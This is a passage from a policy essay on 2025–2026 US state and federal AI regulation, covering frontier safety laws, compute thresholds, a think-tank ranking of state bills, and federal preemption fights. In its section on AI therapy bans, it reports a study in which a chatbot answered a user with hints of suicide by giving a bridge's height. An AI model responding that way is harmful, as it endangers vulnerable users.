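The patchwork objection is also weaker here than it was for privacy. Phillips-Robins and Singer argue that because the two laws are so similar, developers do not yet face the large extra burden that supporters of preemption predicted. Illinois then passed SB 315, a third law on the same pattern. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

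The California, New York and Illinois laws differ in places. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard requires equally rigorous audits, so a federal rule that satisfied California and New York might not satisfy Illinois. But a company can comply with all three laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty, and every company subject to the full set of duties can afford lawyers.

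Some free-market analysts accept this kind of law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### What the computing threshold could miss

SB 53 may cover too little, because it identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them rather than by what they can do. It counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even so, a company that trained efficiently could build a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and California law would not treat it as a frontier model.

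The law might cover the company anyway, since a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer. But many duties apply model by model. The company would not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, however capable it was. Under the law, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving such models. The whistleblower rules also cover dangers from a frontier developer's general-purpose models that fall below the threshold.

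According to the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 article, critics of SB 1047 had already warned that a fixed threshold could miss smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to change the threshold. In the meantime, large developers can choose whether to publish the same information for models below the threshold.

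### The AI Terrible Ten

*The AI Terrible Ten*, which Kolas helped write for ACI and the R Street Institute, sorts state proposals into ten categories, ranks the categories and names the worst law or bill from 2025 in each, although some entries, such as Colorado's, date from earlier. Four model bills from ALEC, which drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, serve as its positive examples. The American Consumer Institute summary lists the ten as follows:

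| Rank | Category | Law or bill named | Signed when ranked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI fairness and anti-bias laws | Colorado's Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence Act | Yes |
| 2 | Precautionary frameworks | Hawaii's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation Act | No |
| 3 | Algorithmic pricing rules | New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act; California's amendments to the Cartwright Act | Yes, both |
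| 4 | Automation taxes | New York's Robot Tax Act | No |
| 5 | Omnibus packages | Florida's Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights | No |
| 6 | Bans on AI mental health care | Nevada's AB 406 | Yes |
| 7 | Frontier model safety laws | New York's RAISE Act | Yes |
| 8 | Content labeling and transparency | California's amendments to its AI Transparency Act | Yes |
| 9 | Ownership of models and their output | Arkansas's act on generative AI ownership | Yes |
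| 10 | Tougher penalties for crimes involving AI | Michigan's amendments to its penal code | No |

The ranking is a judgment about policy ideas and cannot measure harm, because four of the ten entries were only bills and the Colorado act in first place had not taken effect. Hawaii's bill ranks above laws that were already in force. The summary gives no scoring system and no estimate of any entry's cost, so a reader cannot tell why New York's proposed robot tax is worse than Nevada's enacted ban. It also describes the states' approach as "fear-based laws" from the start. The ranking is a legitimate way for two advocacy groups to set out their priorities, but legislators should not read third place as a finding that pricing laws do more damage than frontier laws.

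In *Louisiana's AI bills should avoid the pitfalls of the 'Terrible Ten'*, Bendily, of Louisiana's Pelican Institute, cites the ACI and R Street report against Louisiana bills that resemble its Colorado and Florida entries. She quotes its description of Florida's package as full of "vaguely defined mandates and over-encompassing jargon". She does not adopt the whole list, though. The report ranks a labeling law eighth, while she says that telling people when content is AI-generated can benefit them, provided the rules are not too broad.

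### Algorithmic pricing

The two laws in third place address different problems. New York's law covers stores that use a customer's personal data to set that customer's price. For example, two people might see different prices for the same headphones because software inferred from one person's browsing that they were in a hurry. The law allows this but requires the store to display a notice that an algorithm set the price using the customer's data.

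Supporters argue that shoppers cannot see what other people pay, so they cannot tell when a company has used their data against them. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that the problem could grow as people let AI agents shop for them, because people give these agents more data and more trust.

Kolas and his co-author argue that "price regulations undermine markets". They object that New York's attorney general used the law to send companies threatening letters and to call for more regulation. They also warn states against interfering with basic price signals. That warning applies well to a Maine proposal they cite, which would ban price changes caused by shifts in demand. It applies much less to New York's law, which lets stores charge what they like. A more direct criticism of New York's law is that its notice is not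 very informative. The wording is the same whether the algorithm raised or lowered the price, so it could put shoppers off a good deal.

California's amendments concern collusion. If competing landlords all give their rent data to one software company and charge what it recommends, rents can rise as they would under a cartel, even if the landlords never speak to each other. In 2024, the Justice Department accused the software company RealPage of enabling this. California's law prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing anyone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends.

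Kolas and his co-author quote an expert who says the law is so broad that the state could "accidentally regulate effectively all market transactions". The definition of a shared pricing algorithm is very broad, but using such an algorithm is illegal only if there is also a conspiracy or coercion. Kolas's argument about duplication is stronger, because conspiracies to restrain trade were already illegal in California, whatever tools the conspirators used. The ban on using these algorithms in a conspiracy therefore mainly clarifies existing law, though the rule on coercion adds more.

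### Bans on AI mental health care

Nevada's AB 406 (2025) bars companies from offering AI systems specifically programmed to do the work of a therapist, and from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Illinois passed a similar law the same year. Both states let licensed professionals use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and record-keeping.

Kolas and his co-author write that the two states have banned AI assistance during a shortage of mental health workers, "endangering lives in the process". They offer no evidence of deaths or injuries, and "assistance" is too broad a word because the bans have exceptions for administrative uses. But there is some evidence that the bans could keep out useful treatment. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults a purpose-built therapy chatbot for four weeks, and their symptoms of depression and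 anxiety improved more than those of people on a waiting list. The trial does not show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist, but many people who cannot find a therapist are in much the same position as those on the waiting list.

The case for the laws is that therapy can go badly wrong, and states already require human therapists to have training and a revocable license. The Dartmouth researchers monitored the conversations for safety, which a company selling an app to millions of people might not do. Also in 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested several chatbots, including some marketed for therapy, on messages that hinted at suicide. One chatbot told a user who had just lost a job the height of a well-known bridge.

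These results support testing and supervision more than a complete ban. Nevada's law also creates an odd incentive by targeting systems specifically programmed for therapy. A distressed person there can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot, but a company cannot offer a product built and tested for that person. Kolas's objection is stronger here than against the frontier laws, because Nevada bans a product outright, while the frontier laws mostly require large companies to publish and follow safety plans.

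## Federal preemption and what states should do meanwhile, 2025–2026

Kolas would prefer Congress to settle these questions for the whole country. The American Consumer Institute summary of *The AI Terrible Ten* calls a national policy framework "the ideal solution". Republicans in Congress and the White House tried several times in 2025 and 2026 to limit state AI laws, but Congress did not pass any such limits.

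### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt at federal preemption would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, this moratorium was a central feature of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a broad policy package that the House approved in May 2025. A five-year compromise failed to win enough support in the Senate, which voted 99–1 on July 1 to strike the moratorium.

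Congress usually replaces the state laws it preempts with a federal rule. The moratorium included no such rule, and AI Frontiers, an online publication about AI's effects on society, called it "a prohibition, not preemption". Supporters said it would give Congress time to write a national law. But the moratorium would also have given any company that wanted fewer rules a reason to oppose such a law for the next ten years.

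Kolas does not seem to have written about the moratorium. Many free-market analysts supported it, but that is not evidence that he did. In 2026 he asks for a national framework, which the moratorium did not include.

### The executive order and "big-government federalism"

That fall, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to bills that Congress had to pass. LawAI, a legal research group, thought an attempt to use the annual defense bill would probably fail, and it did. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws", as quoted in CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. The order also took steps to withhold broadband and other federal money from states with "onerous" laws. It gave officials ninety days to identify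 those laws, according to NEPC's *Tomorrow's Mess*.

In their March 2026 R Street article, Kolas and his co-author call this review "an important step to shine light on state overreach", but add that the administration "cannot handle this problem unilaterally" and that Congress needs to help. They praise the order only for publicizing bad laws. A federal list might discourage other legislatures from copying the laws on it, but those laws would stay in force.

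Kolas and his co-author do not explain why the administration can't do more. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, gives some reasons. A lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and the plaintiff has to prove it unconstitutional, which is slow and complex. In Colorado, the Justice Department joined a suit that xAI had already brought, and would find it harder to bring such cases alone. The administration has also put direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Such pressure can stop a bill, but a later president could drop the campaign.

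Kolas gives a broader reason for opposing state AI laws in a blog post. He writes that American AI companies have many advantages, but that "big-government federalism erodes these advantages at every turn" during a technological revolution. *"Big-Government Federalism" and Artificial Intelligence*, a short notice from the Center for the Study of Federalism, quotes the passage and describes the post as a criticism of recent state legislation.

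The phrase is pointed because American conservatives usually treat federalism as a check on big government. Kolas's complaint implies that state governments can be overbearing too, and that many of them regulating at once can hold back an industry. This supports federal preemption only if state laws heavily burden AI companies and a federal law would burden them less.

In the March article, he and his co-author similarly argue that the patchwork of state laws will diminish America's influence in AI, and that "some degree of federal oversight will eventually be essential" to protect interstate markets. Kolas does not seem to have set out a fuller national AI strategy. Neither the article nor the report's summary explains what a national framework should require, who should enforce it or whether states could go further.

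### The White House framework and the bills in Congress

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its own legislative framework, which asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would also shield developers from lawsuits, avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency and not require AI companies to license their training data. The administration wanted a law by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. Kolas does not seem to have commented on the framework, but its light rules and lack of a new agency resemble what he had wanted from a federal privacy law.

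Free-market groups were less happy with the bills that followed. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft bill that covers children's safety, platform liability and intellectual property. It would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers, which would leave much of the patchwork of state laws in place.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it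 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

This draft shows how a national law could disappoint Kolas. It would require two audits a year, a heavier duty than anything in the California and New York frontier laws or the yearly audit Illinois requires. A freeze limited to laws on AI *development* might also leave in place many of the laws he ranks as worst, such as those on pricing and mental health care, because they govern how companies use or sell AI.

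Some free-market analysts have worried about this outcome. *Trump's AI order*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), warns that federal provisions could "prove worse than some state interventions", especially while people can still cross state borders. A company can leave Colorado more easily than it can leave the United States. ITIF's privacy estimates, which Kolas had relied on, also support this concern, putting the cost of a strict federal law at many times that of a lenient one.

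Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September 2026. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards.

Democrats then won the November midterms decisively. Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 act, took a House seat from the Republicans with AI accountability in his platform, according to Marwick (2026), *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard with tougher oversight. If it does, Kolas may get preemption only in a law that regulates AI more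 than he wants.

### How big the patchwork is

Kolas and his co-author open the March article with a count of more than 1,500 state bills that have some "nexus" with AI. The Free State Foundation (2026), another free-market think tank, counted 726 pending bills the same month. The gap presumably reflects how broadly each defines an AI bill.

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145 of them, or 12 percent, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). R Street instead counts more than 180 new laws for that year, and ALEC counts 118, according to Power 107's *ALEC urges states to adopt 'light-touch' AI regulation*.

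In *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), published by the socially conservative think tank Institute for Family Studies (IFS), Jared Hayden reports that 81 percent of the AI laws passed in 2025 contained no mandates for private AI companies. The other 19 percent would be about 22 laws using ALEC's total and about 34 using R Street's.

The number of bills shows how much legislators are proposing, which matters to lobbyists and to investors trying to guess what the law will be in two years. The IFS percentage shows how few of the new laws already bind AI companies, which matters more to compliance departments. Both can be right, because Kolas and his co-author are mostly warning about what is coming, while IFS is describing what exists. But the count of 1,500 bills is not evidence of how many burdens companies already face, and the report's summary blurs the difference between proposed and existing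 rules when it says that governments have already responded with a "regulatory briar patch".

The IFS figure covers only one year, so it leaves out Colorado's 2024 act. It may also miss duties on employers, landlords and insurers that use AI but don't develop it, and it gives California's SB 53 the same weight as a minor law.

Neither figure measures how much the laws differ, which is what makes them a patchwork. Many of the bills cover unrelated subjects. The Free State Foundation's examples include an Illinois bill on developers' safety protocols and a Minnesota bill against using consumer data to set prices, and few companies would have to worry about both. Kolas and his co-author partly recognize this when they write that the patchwork is several distinct patchworks.

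Chatbots may be their best example. They write that each state has its own definitions, aims and compliance rules, and that some laws cover chatbots in general while others cover only AI companions, children or therapy. They also object that legislators have text chatbots like ChatGPT in mind. Bills in Washington, Oregon and Pennsylvania would require notices telling people they are dealing with AI. These notices, they say, could interrupt AI that helps people with hearing or cognitive difficulties in real time. A legislature could solve that problem with an exemption, but only if it anticipated the problem.

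Other sources also give evidence of real differences. S&P Global describes the 2026 Colorado and Connecticut laws as "markedly different approaches". Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a month after Colorado abandoned its original model, New York's Senate passed a bill based on it, with independent audits added.

AI Frontiers knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once, though it accepted that the added burden may be costly. Branch, a policy counsel at the consumer group Public Citizen, argues in *AI needs rules* that instead of building fifty versions of a product, large companies follow the strictest major state, often California, and use that version everywhere, as many did after California passed its privacy law.

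This works when one state asks for more of the same thing, such as a faster incident report, but less well when two states require differently worded notices. Branch's argument also supports another of Kolas's complaints. Kolas and his co-author expect the big Democratic states of California and New York to shape national AI policy more than other states. If companies build to California's rules, people in Ohio get those rules without having voted for anyone who wrote them.

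Branch adds that booming investment and record valuations show that state laws are not harming innovation. That evidence mostly concerns the largest companies, while Kolas worries about small ones. Investment might also have been higher without the laws.

The March article, *AI Policy Contagion*, also contains a tension. Kolas and his co-author complain that states are copying each other's bad ideas, as when Florida's "AI Bill of Rights" inspired one in Louisiana. Copying gives companies more laws to follow, but it also makes those laws more alike, which reduces the patchwork problem unless each state changes what it copies.

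### The case for leaving states alone

Some of the strongest opposition to preemption came from conservatives. Cochrane (2025) wrote in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, an op-ed for the Heritage Foundation, that the moratorium would stop states from enforcing commonsense safeguards just as AI began to upend society. In the version Fox News published, he argued that the ban's wording was broad enough to cover laws that few people would call AI laws. For example, at least twelve states required parental consent or age checks for minors on social media, and courts might treat those laws as regulating "automated decision systems". The moratorium might also block parts of state privacy laws that limit the use of algorithms to predict people's behavior.

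These objections apply to one badly drafted bill, and a narrower one could avoid them. The Heritage Foundation's later *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* goes further, proposing a system modeled on corporate law, where each state has its own rules of incorporation. Congress would let both the states and the federal government offer "AI charters", which developers and deployers could choose to adopt. States could then compete to write good rules. But for this to reduce the patchwork, other states would presumably have to accept a company's charter in place of their own rules, which would itself be a kind of preemption.

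Republican state legislators mostly argue more simply that Congress is too slow. In Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator whose AI bill the Trump administration opposed, says of Congress that "they not only will not act, they can't act", and Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania state senator, says "it just takes too long".

State attorneys general had a more direct interest because they enforce many of these laws. In a message that the Rowan County Democrats reposted, Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, warned that a few paragraphs in a budget bill of about 1,000 pages could "wipe out years of consumer protection laws". In *AI Regulation's State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership*, Longe and Barkley (2025) count forty attorneys general and 260 state legislators who opposed preemption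 in 2025. Longe and Barkley support preemption and say these officials were "protecting turf".

Most attorneys general wanted their states to keep the power to pass AI laws. Their opposition is awkward for Kolas, even though officials tend to defend their own powers, because he proposes that states enforce existing laws instead of passing new AI laws, and that work falls largely to attorneys general.

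### The models Kolas recommends

Until Congress acts, Kolas and his co-author want state legislators to start by surveying the laws that already apply to AI. They then recommend model bills from ALEC, including the four in their report. The March article explains three of the ideas behind ALEC's bills and adds that states can combine them with clearer laws against online child predators.

The most ambitious proposal is the right to compute, which ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) describes as a right to own and use private computing resources for lawful purposes. The government may restrict that right only through a rule that is "narrowly tailored" to a "compelling government interest". Montana passed the first such law in 2025, and Kolas and his co-author say New Hampshire, Ohio, South Dakota and South Carolina are considering one.

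The two phrases come from the constitutional test that courts apply to the most suspect laws, such as those that restrict speech because of its content. For ordinary business regulation, a state usually needs only a rational reason. If a state with a right to compute required employers to test hiring software for bias, it might have to show that preventing discrimination was a compelling goal and that no less restrictive rule would achieve it.

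Kolas and his co-author say right-to-compute laws do not ban regulation, and that the test should be "the benchmark for all regulation". That would be an enormous change, since many ordinary safety and licensing rules might fail it. A right-to-compute law is probably weaker than it sounds. One legislature cannot normally bind the next by statute, so a later AI law could override it, though it would constrain state agencies and cities more. It also would not protect a Montana company from California's rules when it sells software there.

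A learning laboratory is a program for reviewing outdated laws and recommending better ones. The report's summary praises Utah for this "regulatory co-learning". Utah's program, created in 2024, lets a state office study a use of AI with the companies involved and temporarily relax some rules for them. It resembles the regulatory sandboxes Kolas promoted in Ohio, except that its main product is advice to legislators. Such a program could suit AI therapy well, because a state could gather evidence before deciding whether to ban it.

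ALEC's tax bill would prohibit state taxes that single out AI products, services, algorithms or data centers. It would rule out a tax like New York's proposed robot tax but leave general sales and income taxes alone. ALEC calls this neutral, but its description mentions only special taxes, and a fully neutral law would also rule out special tax breaks for data centers.

ALEC's principle on crime is that states should target harmful conduct, and that illegal acts remain illegal whatever tools people use. A state might clarify, for example, that its law against child sexual abuse material covers images made with AI. Kolas's report objects, however, to criminal laws that increase the penalty because the offender used AI.

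Kolas also favors "technology-neutral rules", according to Ginn's summary of their interview. The approach to crime is technology-neutral, but the right to compute is not, because it gives computing more protection from regulation than most other businesses get.

### How his advice has changed since 2023

Kolas's first choice is still federal preemption, but his advice to states in the meantime has changed considerably. In 2023 he wanted a narrow federal privacy law that would preempt state ones and, until it passed, matching state privacy laws, created through interstate compacts or by copying an existing law. In 2026 he and his co-author want states to hold back, rely on existing law and adopt policy models that mostly restrain government. The title of the 2023 brief, *A Federalism Opportunity in a Congressional Failure*, uses "federalism" much more favorably than the phrase "big-government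 federalism" does.

Kolas does not explain the change in the March article, but differences between privacy and AI regulation probably account for some of it. Older laws gave people few of the rights that privacy acts create, such as the right to have a company delete their data, but Kolas thinks older laws already cover discrimination and fraud involving AI. States in 2023 could also copy privacy laws that businesses found tolerable, whereas the first comprehensive AI law was Colorado's, which he did not want any state to copy.

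The frontier laws are harder to explain this way. New York and Illinois largely followed California's pattern, much as Kolas told states to do about privacy in 2023, but his 2026 report lists New York's RAISE Act among the ten worst policies. He now seems to care more about how much state laws require than about whether they match.
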